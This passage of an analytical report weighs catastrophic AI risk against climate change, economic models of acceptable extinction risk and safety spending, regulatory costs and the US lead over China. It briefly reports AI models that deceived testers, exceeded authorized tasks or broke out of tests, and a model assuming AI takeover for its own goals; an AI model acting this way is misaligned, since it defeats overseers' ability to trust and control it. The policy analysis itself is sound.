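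### Likenesses and differences

The table compares AI risk and climate change on the points that matter most for timing. It draws mainly on two essays. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* appeared soon after the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and *Notes from the other existential risk* is by someone who has spent most of their career on climate work.

| | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
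|---|---|---|
| How damage builds up | Gases accumulate, and each fraction of a degree adds harm | Misuse grows with capability; loss of control may have an unknown threshold |
| Measurement | Temperature and gas concentrations | No agreed measure of risk |
| Expert agreement | Broad agreement on the cause | Estimates from 0% to 70% |
| Who causes it | Billions of emitters | A handful of frontier developers, at least for now |
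| Cost of protection over time | Has fallen steeply | Unknown |
| Effect of a late start | More warming, but people can still cut emissions and adapt | No remedy after extinction or a permanent loss of control |

Delay does less harm when a danger accumulates slowly. In 2008, Dietz and Stern put the concentration of greenhouse gases at about 430 parts per million, rising by about 2.5 a year, so a year's delay raised it by roughly 0.6%. By contrast, a year of AI development can bring several new models, each with abilities the last one lacked.

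Weitzman notes that the climate may go on responding for centuries even after emissions stop. A government that stops the training of a dangerous model faces no such lag, provided that the weights of earlier models have not already spread. Controlling AI is therefore much more effective early than late.

The small number of developers is a major advantage in regulating AI. Inspectors could visit every company at the frontier, whereas they could never check every car and boiler. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* adds that safety measures would cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the world's energy system. That is true of testing and research, but the estimate leaves out the income people would forgo under a long slowdown.

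*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that restraint is harder to defend for AI than for fossil fuels because nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. This slightly overstates the contrast, since fossil fuels powered most industrial growth and poor countries had good reason to want more of them. A substitute eventually made restraint easier. By 2023, solar panels cost about 1/400 of what they did in 1975, and solar power was cheaper than coal.

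According to the earlier essay, safe AI will probably never beat unsafe AI on price. Customers pay for systems that follow instructions, so some safety work pays for itself, but few will pay extra to protect strangers from a pandemic. Dietz and Stern attribute falling technology costs to learning and economies of scale, so somebody has to buy the expensive early versions before costs can fall. A government that waits for cheap safety techniques may wait a long time if nobody is paying to develop them.

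### How long climate diplomacy took

The first World Climate Conference met in 1979. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto's binding limits in 2001, partly because they exempted China and India. China has at times tied climate talks to its other disputes with the United States.

Countries took 23 years to get from the climate convention to the Paris Agreement. An AI process that began today and moved at the same speed would reach a comparable agreement in late 2049, more than two decades after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

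Diplomacy can move faster when few companies make the dangerous product. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only two years after they adopted a framework convention to protect it. Frontier AI is more like the industry that made those chemicals than like the farms, cars and power stations that emit greenhouse gases. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes, while a frontier developer that holds back has no equally profitable product to offer instead.

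### What writers on AI take from the climate movement

The most useful advice is to start before anyone knows the solution. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that campaigners in the 1970s could not have designed today's climate policies because the technology did not exist. But they and their successors built organizations and earned politicians' trust. When Congress was ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, those organizations had detailed proposals ready.

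The essay recommends building the same kind of capacity for AI, which fits the argument that testing bodies take years to set up. Its assurance that there was still time to prepare looks weaker now, because it assumed that the serious risks lay in the medium and long run. Congress also cut back many of the act's subsidies in 2025, so even a well-prepared victory may not last.

Both essays warn against relying on fear. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that constant talk of doom produced denial and helplessness. Campaigners also presented the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, which climate science had never described, and had to rebuild their message when 2024 became the first full year above it. Arguments over exactly when human-level AI will arrive could cause the same problem. The essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were worried about job losses and only 27% about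 AI systems with harmful aims of their own, the lowest figure for any concern.

Alarm gets attention, as Coxon's resignation did in September 2026, but lasting support is harder to win. The essay makes the same point about disasters, arguing that Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not produce changes in proportion to the problem. The essay predicts that the shock of the Hugging Face break-in will fade unless a broad movement keeps up the pressure.

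The essay concedes that climate campaigners were mostly wrong about China, which they saw as a country that refused binding targets and helped to wreck the Copenhagen summit. China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. The essay concludes that dismissing a rival early can be a serious mistake, though it notes that China is still the largest emitter and that its cooperation needs checking. The example is encouraging but limited, because China had a commercial reason to build solar panels and would need a different reason to hold back its AI companies.

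Campaigners also spent years treating adaptation to a warmer world as surrender. Al Gore called it "a kind of laziness" in 1992 and later changed his mind. AI safety advocates could make the same mistake about hospitals, vaccines and secure software. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is useful even to people who reject their view of the risk.

*Is AI safety the new climate change?* goes further, suggesting that both problems now lack political will more than technical answers. It quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who describes a list of about 40 fairly easy steps that would probably remove much of the risk from AI systems with the wrong aims. Lifland would disagree. He thinks that making superintelligence safe could take many years, in which case political will alone would not be enough.

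### Does one winner take everything?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) rejects the comparison. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The essay's argument is about how the incentive to cheat changes over time.

The climate comparison ranks each country's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In the short run, a country does best if it pollutes while others cut emissions (4), less well if everyone cuts (3), worse if everyone pollutes (2), and worst if it cuts alone (1). Polluting is the better choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. As damage mounts, a stable climate becomes worth more than the savings from pollution. Cutting together then ranks 4 and polluting while others cut ranks 3. In this second game, called a stag hunt, each country wants to cut if it trusts the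 others to cut too.

The essay argues that AI remains a prisoner's dilemma. Using AI does not deplete it the way overfishing depletes fish stocks, and a leader's advantage may grow. The game may have only one round, and rivals cannot see each other's progress clearly. Governments may believe that the first country to control a superintelligence would be secure forever, and if they do, they will race to be first even if the belief is false.

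The account overrates climate diplomacy. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement even though climate damage has mounted for decades. The account may also be too pessimistic about AI. Sacks observes that leading models keep overtaking one another, which suggests that the contest has had many rounds so far.

The best counterargument, which the essay itself makes, is that a country wins the prize only if it can control what it builds. We can illustrate this by treating the ranks as amounts and assuming that a country that races alone gets 4 if it keeps control, with probability *p*, and 1 if it does not. Its expected result is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which beats the 3 it would get from joint restraint only if *p* is more than two-thirds. The exact threshold is meaningless because the ranks are not real quantities, but the calculation shows how evidence that developers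 are losing control could turn the race into a stag hunt. Even then, a country that expected its rival to race might race too, so governments would still need a way to check on each other.

### When a policy ramp would suit AI

If AI risk grows slowly and visibly, a policy ramp makes sense for AI too. Early failures would be small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. Governments could begin with cheap measures, tighten them as the danger grew, and avoid paying for strict rules years before anyone needed them.

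How long they could wait depends on how fast the risk grows. The earlier break-even for a strict rule was 0.09% a year. If the rule would prevent half of the risk, it becomes worthwhile when the total risk reaches 0.18% a year. A risk that starts at 0.02% in the first year and rises by 0.02 percentage points each year reaches that level in the ninth year. If it doubles every year instead, it passes that level in the fifth. In the second case, a legislature that needs four years to pass a law and bring it into force would have to start in the first year, when the risk would still look negligible.

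Nordhaus's ramp also begins with an immediate price on carbon, and he wrote that his modest path would go far beyond what the world was then doing. The nearest equivalent for AI would be disclosure and outside testing now, with stricter measures later. Anthropic followed a similar path, but it went from backing disclosure laws to calling for a slowdown in about a year, while Nordhaus had planned for a century.

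Some climate economists now favor the opposite path. *Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) treats emission cuts partly as insurance. In their model, the best carbon price starts high and falls as people learn how bad the damage will be and as technology makes cuts cheaper. They also find that delay is very expensive. *CO2 as a Risky Asset* (2024) likewise finds that the risk of severe long-term damage justifies strict near-term cuts.

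For AI, that shape would mean starting with strict limits, which regulators would loosen as researchers ruled out particular dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly advise adopting a risky technology slowly at first. Like a gradual ramp, starting strict would work only if regulators had tests good enough to judge when to change the rules.

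## How much catastrophic risk economic growth could justify

Nordhaus and Stern disagreed about how much income people should give up to limit climate change. Economists have since asked how large a chance of extinction from AI would be worth accepting in return for much faster growth. Their answers range from almost zero to more than 90%, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

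### Jones's simplest model

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger from those years arrive at once, and that the survivors then enjoy their new income forever.

The model requires a value for being alive in the same units as income. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

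Suppose first that a 10% rise in consumption adds the same amount to anyone's well-being, rich or poor. Economists call this logarithmic utility. Well-being then starts at 6 and rises by 0.10 for each year that the AI runs. The chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−0.01*T*), so expected well-being is:

e^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.10*T*)

One more year adds 0.10 to the survivors' well-being and brings a 1% chance of losing all of it. Society should stop when the gain equals the expected loss:

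0.10 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.10*T*), so *T* = 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 40 years

By then consumption is 55 times as high, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Jones's table gives the same figures. A society that followed this rule would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for that increase in consumption.

The result is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the formula gives 50 − 60 = −10, so society should never switch the AI on. The break-even risk is 0.10/6, or about 1.7% a year.

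### Why a little more risk aversion changes the answer

Most people would get less from a 10% raise if they were already rich. Economists use a number called risk aversion to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is 1 in the logarithmic case. When risk aversion is 2, well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. Well-being is then 6 today, as before. It rises to 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if consumption grows tenfold, but it can never exceed 7.

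Another year of AI now adds 0.10/*c* to well-being, with an expected loss of 0.01 × (7 − 1/*c*). These are equal when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth, consumption reaches that level in 4.5 years, with a 96% chance of survival. This also matches the paper. At a risk aversion of 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, after running a 2% risk.

The two answers differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when risk aversion is 2 but not when utility is logarithmic. In both cases, society should stop once the value of a year of life rises from six years' consumption to ten. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold to reach that point. With a risk aversion of 2, a 57% rise is enough, because extra consumption soon adds little to well-being and people care more about staying alive.

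Even infinite wealth would only bring a move from 6 to the ceiling of 7, which justifies at most a one-in-seven chance of losing everything. Jones also has a fuller model, in which the risk comes once, at the start, and the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. Because ordinary growth would provide part of the gain anyway, the largest acceptable risk falls to 7%, or to under 3% if risk aversion is 3.

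Nobody knows the correct value. In the fuller model, a society with logarithmic utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, an implication Jones finds unappealing. Much of the economics literature uses values above 1, and at those values higher income alone is a poor reason to accept a risk as large as many AI researchers estimate.

The model also predicts that rich and poor people will disagree. At a risk aversion of 2, someone living on half the average US consumption would want to switch the AI on if the risk were below 4% a year, while someone with twice the average would refuse if it were above 0.8%.

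### Why longer lives count for more than money

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. In his fuller model, Jones assumes the AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
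|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points.

Extra income adds little well-being to years that are already close to the ceiling, while an extra year of life adds a whole year of well-being. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change the number of years people live. In his model, the future is worth 325 units without AI, 342 with 10% growth, and 458 with growth and longer lives. Risking extinction for both growth and longer lives is worthwhile if the chance of survival is above 325/458, or 71%. If AI doubled life expectancy without raising growth, a risk of about 26% would still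 be worthwhile by the same equations.

Doubling life expectancy is an extreme assumption. The LEAP panel's forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress are more modest, at 5% growth and ten more years of life. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, growth of 5% would justify a risk of about 3%. Cutting the death rate by a tenth as well would raise the justifiable risk to about 8%.

That equals the eight percentage points that rapid progress adds to the panel's estimated chance of a global catastrophe. Such a catastrophe might not cause extinction, so on these figures the model might favor rapid progress. But the model assumes the gains arrive at once, while the panel expects them to take decades, and this delay would lower the acceptable risk.

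Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones gives later years much more weight, the extinction risk acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy more value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

These results compare running a dangerous AI with never running it. Jones acknowledges that society could also wait until safety research makes it less dangerous. Houlden added that option in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that a pause is best in some cases. The health gains also justify risking extinction only if a specialized and much safer AI could not find the same cures.

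### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which is what a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. US agencies use a similar figure to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

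If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of US output, which is about $85,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person, and over ten years it is about 12%.

Those sums assume that the money would remove the whole risk. If it removed only half, it would be worth paying only half as much.

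Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans reduced economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%, less than a third of the 1% in his example. He admits that the pandemic was short and that few people think the response was ideal. The response shows that people will accept large losses to avoid death, but not that money would make AI safer. In the pandemic, people at least knew that staying home reduced their chance of infection.

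Jones's full model therefore includes how well the spending works. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

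| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied these assumptions, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

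The best safety budget is zero in cases where the risk is tiny or spending does very little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the first dollar buys about $3 worth of expected safety. If spending were a fifth as effective, that dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. The case for a huge safety budget therefore depends on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes this point about safety research.

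The baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP is hard to take literally. It amounts to more than $13,000 per American each year, and a few thousand safety researchers could not usefully spend even a small part of the total. But a government can use the argument without accepting the figure. It could start with a budget well below 1% of GDP and spend more if the work produced useful results.

### No need to appeal to distant generations

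Jones's baseline gives no weight to anyone not yet born. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom Jones cites, likewise argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against catastrophes even without counting future generations.

Suppose a $100 billion safety program lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $10,000 to each person, or about $3.4 trillion for the 340 million people in the United States. The program would easily pass the cost-benefit test that regulators apply to car brakes and drinking water. This calculation counts only people alive today, so a voter can support the program without holding any view about future generations.

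This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to justify burdens to the people who bear them, because the method is familiar and the beneficiaries are already alive. But the figure of 0.1 points is still someone's judgment.

Ignoring future generations also weakens the case for slowing AI down, because the patients who would die during a delay then count for much more.

### Economists who might not build it at all

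*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It assumes this AI will take over most important decisions, because companies that kept slower humans in charge would lose to those that did not, and the AI would seek resources for its own goals. It treats this takeover as irreversible.

In their best scenario, the AI's aims are good for people, and the economy grows about as fast as its computing hardware, which has historically improved by 20% to 30% a year. In the others, the AI's aims conflict with human interests, and it may cause extinction immediately, or years later after gaining some new ability.

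They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to make the bad scenarios less likely, even if they were already improbable. If the planner could not eliminate the risk, the best choice would often be not to develop such AI at all. As in Jones's model, that conclusion reverses only if well-being has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

The model's results depend heavily on its takeover assumption. Someone who expects people to keep control of powerful AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would reject the model for that reason. But the model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so it may understate the total risk.

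*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports Growiec and Prettner's observation that people who think extinction is more likely become more impatient, because they expect less of a future. They then invest less in reducing the risk. Fear of AI could therefore weaken support for work to make it safer.

### Counting the people who die while AI is delayed

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most direct case that delaying superintelligence causes deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play stays alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within a century.

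His first calculation compares remaining life expectancy with and without superintelligence. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If launching it had a chance *x* of killing everyone, the average would be (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

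This compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The next table shows how long a wait would maximize the life expectancy of people alive today, if every future year counts equally.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
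| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting to launch AI is worthwhile as long as safety research saves more lives than are lost during the wait. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about two percentage points. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. At a 20% risk, 80% of them would have survived a launch, so a year of waiting also loses about 2% of the population. In this case, waiting stops being worthwhile after eight months.

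The assumed death rate is too high for short waits. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by dividing 1 by the 40 years that people have left, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The rate will rise as people now alive grow old, but a delay of a few years causes about a third as many deaths as the model implies. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter because people age during it.

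Even without that correction, waiting is sometimes optimal in the model. Irving's risk estimate of 50% would justify a wait of about four years if safety research halved the risk each year, and about nine years if it cut the risk by a tenth each year. An estimate of 10% would justify a wait of about a year and a half in the first case and no wait in the second.

### When Bostrom favors speed and when he favors delay

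Bostrom favors an early launch of superintelligence if the starting risk is low. He also favors it if safety research hardly lowers the risk, because people would die during the wait for little gain in safety, or if the research works so fast that a short wait is enough. The case for launching early is stronger if life would be much better after superintelligence, or if the wait itself is dangerous, for example because slightly weaker AI helps terrorists make biological weapons.

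Long delays make sense when the starting risk is high and safety research makes steady but unspectacular progress. Giving later years less weight usually lengthens the justified wait, because it reduces the value of living for centuries. At a discount rate of 3%, a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years. A medical breakthrough that did not depend on superintelligence would also favor waiting, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

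He thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. He advises reaching that point quickly and moving slowly afterward. In one set of eight scenarios, he assumes that the risk at first falls at a rate of 70% a year, then 25%, and then much more slowly. If the original risk is 20%, the best pause ranges from none to 1.3 years.

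Amodei gave a similar reason for not supporting a slowdown in 2023. But a late pause requires developers to stop just when their system is most valuable. It also assumes that a finished system is safe to study, which may be false if the system can deceive its testers or break out of the test, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Bostrom does not claim that his results settle what governments should do. He lists many ways in which a pause could backfire:

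- It could come too early, so that people lose patience before one would be useful.
- An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programs.
- Computing power could keep growing during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- A short pause could turn into a permanent ban.

He is most comfortable with a leading developer giving up some of its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

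In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as arguing mostly for haste and calls such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This reading gives too little weight to what the paper says about pausing, but readers could easily remember the 97% and forget the rest.

A more basic weakness of the 97% figure is that the model adds up years of life and ignores who gets them. It would treat a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second bargain, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important.

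The model also leaves out people who have not been born. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of this choice replied that governments rarely give much weight to people in future millennia and care relatively little even about living people in other countries. This is true, but it does not justify those priorities. In another exchange about the paper, someone said that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The defender agreed and saw the paper as examining one part of a larger moral view.

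### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Jones and Bostrom ask how much danger to accept for a benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether the trade-off exists. A society that stops developing remains exposed indefinitely to any dangerous technologies it already has, such as nuclear weapons, but many models assume it is perfectly safe.

Suppose a society must pass through a stage of development in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, until new defenses remove the danger. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. If growth is twice as fast, so the stage lasts 25 years, the total risk is about 2.5%.

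Growth may also make people more careful. In Jones's model, the value of a year of life rises with income, so a richer society will give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the annual risk of existential catastrophe to rise and then fall as society becomes richer, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

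This is the best theoretical support for the claim that wealth pays for later protection, but it applies to AI only in a limited way. In a 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner made the claim for growth that speeds up all sectors alike. Racing ahead in AI could speed up the danger more than the defenses.

The other condition concerns risks that come from taking a new step, such as training a more capable model. Moving faster does not reduce the number of steps. According to a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), speed leaves this kind of risk unchanged if it only brings the same experiments forward. Speed raises the risk if danger grows more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, as it would if testing were rushed. For example, if doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, society gets through the steps in half the time but runs twice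 the total risk.

Richer societies may not act on their greater interest in safety, either. In a 2019 discussion of the early draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic pointed out that countries, however rich, buy dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad adds that technology may drive the worst risks more than consumption does, and that real societies may not behave as well as the ideal one in the model.

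Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that halting all growth would probably be a mistake. Their result is much less informative about slowing frontier AI for a year or two while medicine, energy and safety research continue.

### Guesses, and people who never agreed

Every model here depends on the probability of catastrophe, for which nobody has a reliable estimate. Jones calls his figures of 1% and 2% "completely made up", yet moving from one to the other changes his model's answer from running the AI for 40 years to never starting it. Experts' guesses are so far apart that anyone could pick one and produce a mathematical argument for nearly any policy.

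Some conclusions don't depend on a precise probability of extinction. If well-being has a ceiling as low as the one Jones uses at a risk aversion of 2, no amount of extra income justifies more than about a 7% chance of extinction. Anyone who believes the risk is 10% and still wants to go ahead therefore has to argue that AI would lengthen lives, that waiting is dangerous, or that extra income adds more to well-being than this ceiling allows. Likewise, anyone who wants a long delay has to say how much safer it would make AI, since a delay that doesn't improve safety only adds deaths.

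The models also leave out consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a developer that launches superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who said no. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström reaches 65. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life largely from risks that people choose, such as taking dangerous jobs for higher pay. Applying that estimate to a risk imposed by others treats the risk as if people had chosen it.

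Decision-makers may also be unusually willing to gamble. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival would accept more. Bostrom notes that participants in a successful launch could gain disproportionate profit and glory.

Delay also affects people who never agreed to it. A patient with incurable cancer might accept a large risk for a chance of a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old might refuse the same risk. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch. No pace of development could suit everyone, so requiring everyone's consent would rule out both going ahead and holding back.

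It also matters who makes this choice. A legislature can weigh the patient's interests against the 20-year-old's, and its members, unlike a company's board, have to answer to both at the next election. But Americans are only about 4% of humanity, so even if Congress voted on it, most of the people at risk would have no say.

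## What restraint would cost in money and in the lead over China

Disclosure and testing cost frontier developers little money, while the much larger cost of slowing development is harder to estimate.

### The price of compliance

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a draft of Europe's rules for general-purpose models. It assumed that each new model would need five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, two rounds of outside evaluation, and new systems for documentation and quality control. The total was about €0.8 million for a model that costs €61 million to build, or 1.34% of the cost of building it. For a €2 billion model, it was about €1.4 million, or 0.07%. The percentage falls because the cost of testing grows much more slowly than the cost of chips.

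The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and the final law differs from the draft. But even if compliance cost ten times the estimate, it would add less than 1% to the cost of the largest models.

Other estimates for the AI Act are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that compliance makes up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also predicted that the act would cut AI investment by almost 20%. These figures mainly concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, where a small company might pay up to €400,000, much of it for a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that European Commission staff called counting this cost "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already had quality management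 systems.

The Commission probably underestimated the costs. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission first put the maximum cost to a company at €10,000 and later conceded that several of its estimates might be too low. The Commission expects postponing the high-risk rules to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.001% of the EU's yearly output.

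There is no official estimate of what developers will pay under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier safety plans. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) covered only the state's costs, including about $2 million a year for its Department of Justice. The version it analyzed required yearly outside audits from 2030, a requirement the final law dropped. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. The law's most demanding requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review.

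The nearest American figure comes from the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule for frontier models, which officials expected to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that each company would spend 333 hours a year if the rule covered 15 companies, the most officials expected. Trade groups called the official figure far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Even the top of that range is less than 0.2% of $500 million. Rinehart has little faith in official estimates generally. Federal auditors once found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

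### Safety rules compared with chip sales

Scott Alexander uses similar figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* to argue that safety rules hardly affect the race. He estimates that testing for dangerous abilities would cost a large developer about $25 million a year. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would raise the true cost to about 1%. He allows another 1% for rules that safety advocates might seek next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

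Alexander puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one. Adding 2% to costs would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about two to one, so he finds it odd that some of the loudest critics of safety rules, including Sacks, favor such sales.

He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, reducing the advantage from 10 times to 9.8 would shorten the United States' lead by three to six days. Reducing it to 2 times would leave a lead of about four to seven months.

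Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that most of the burden is indirect. It gives the example of Facebook, whose legal department is about 2.5% of its staff but slows the company by far more than that. More compliance work might also put off the young researchers whom AI companies most want to hire, and rules tend to accumulate. Alexander answered on Strange Loop Canon that his 1% figure already included this kind of friction.

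Neither of them has measured how much friction slows research. If it slowed research by 5%, American companies would lose about 18 days of progress a year, which is several times Alexander's figure and would add up over time. The slowdown would still take many years to do as much damage as the chip sales he describes.

Alexander's conclusion holds for disclosure, testing and whistleblower protection, but not for pacing. Amodei would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in their research, and that delay is at least ten times the loss Alexander calculates.

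### OpenAI's delay

Developers have sometimes accepted delays that no law required. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

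Customers therefore waited at most a month or two for a new model. The decision, like the government-ordered withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June, set back one company while its American rivals kept going, so it probably had little effect on the US lead over China.

The case shows that a company under heavy competitive pressure will sometimes hold a model back. It is weaker evidence that companies will accept losses to protect people who aren't their customers, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. A harder test would be a model that worked perfectly for customers but could help someone make a pathogen.

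### How long the lead is

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead over China in AI capabilities at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn much from American ones, by using their algorithms and by training on the outputs of their models, a technique called distillation.

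On these figures, China would progress at between a third and two-thirds of the current American pace. American companies could slow to roughly that pace and keep their lead, as long as their slower progress also gave China less to copy.

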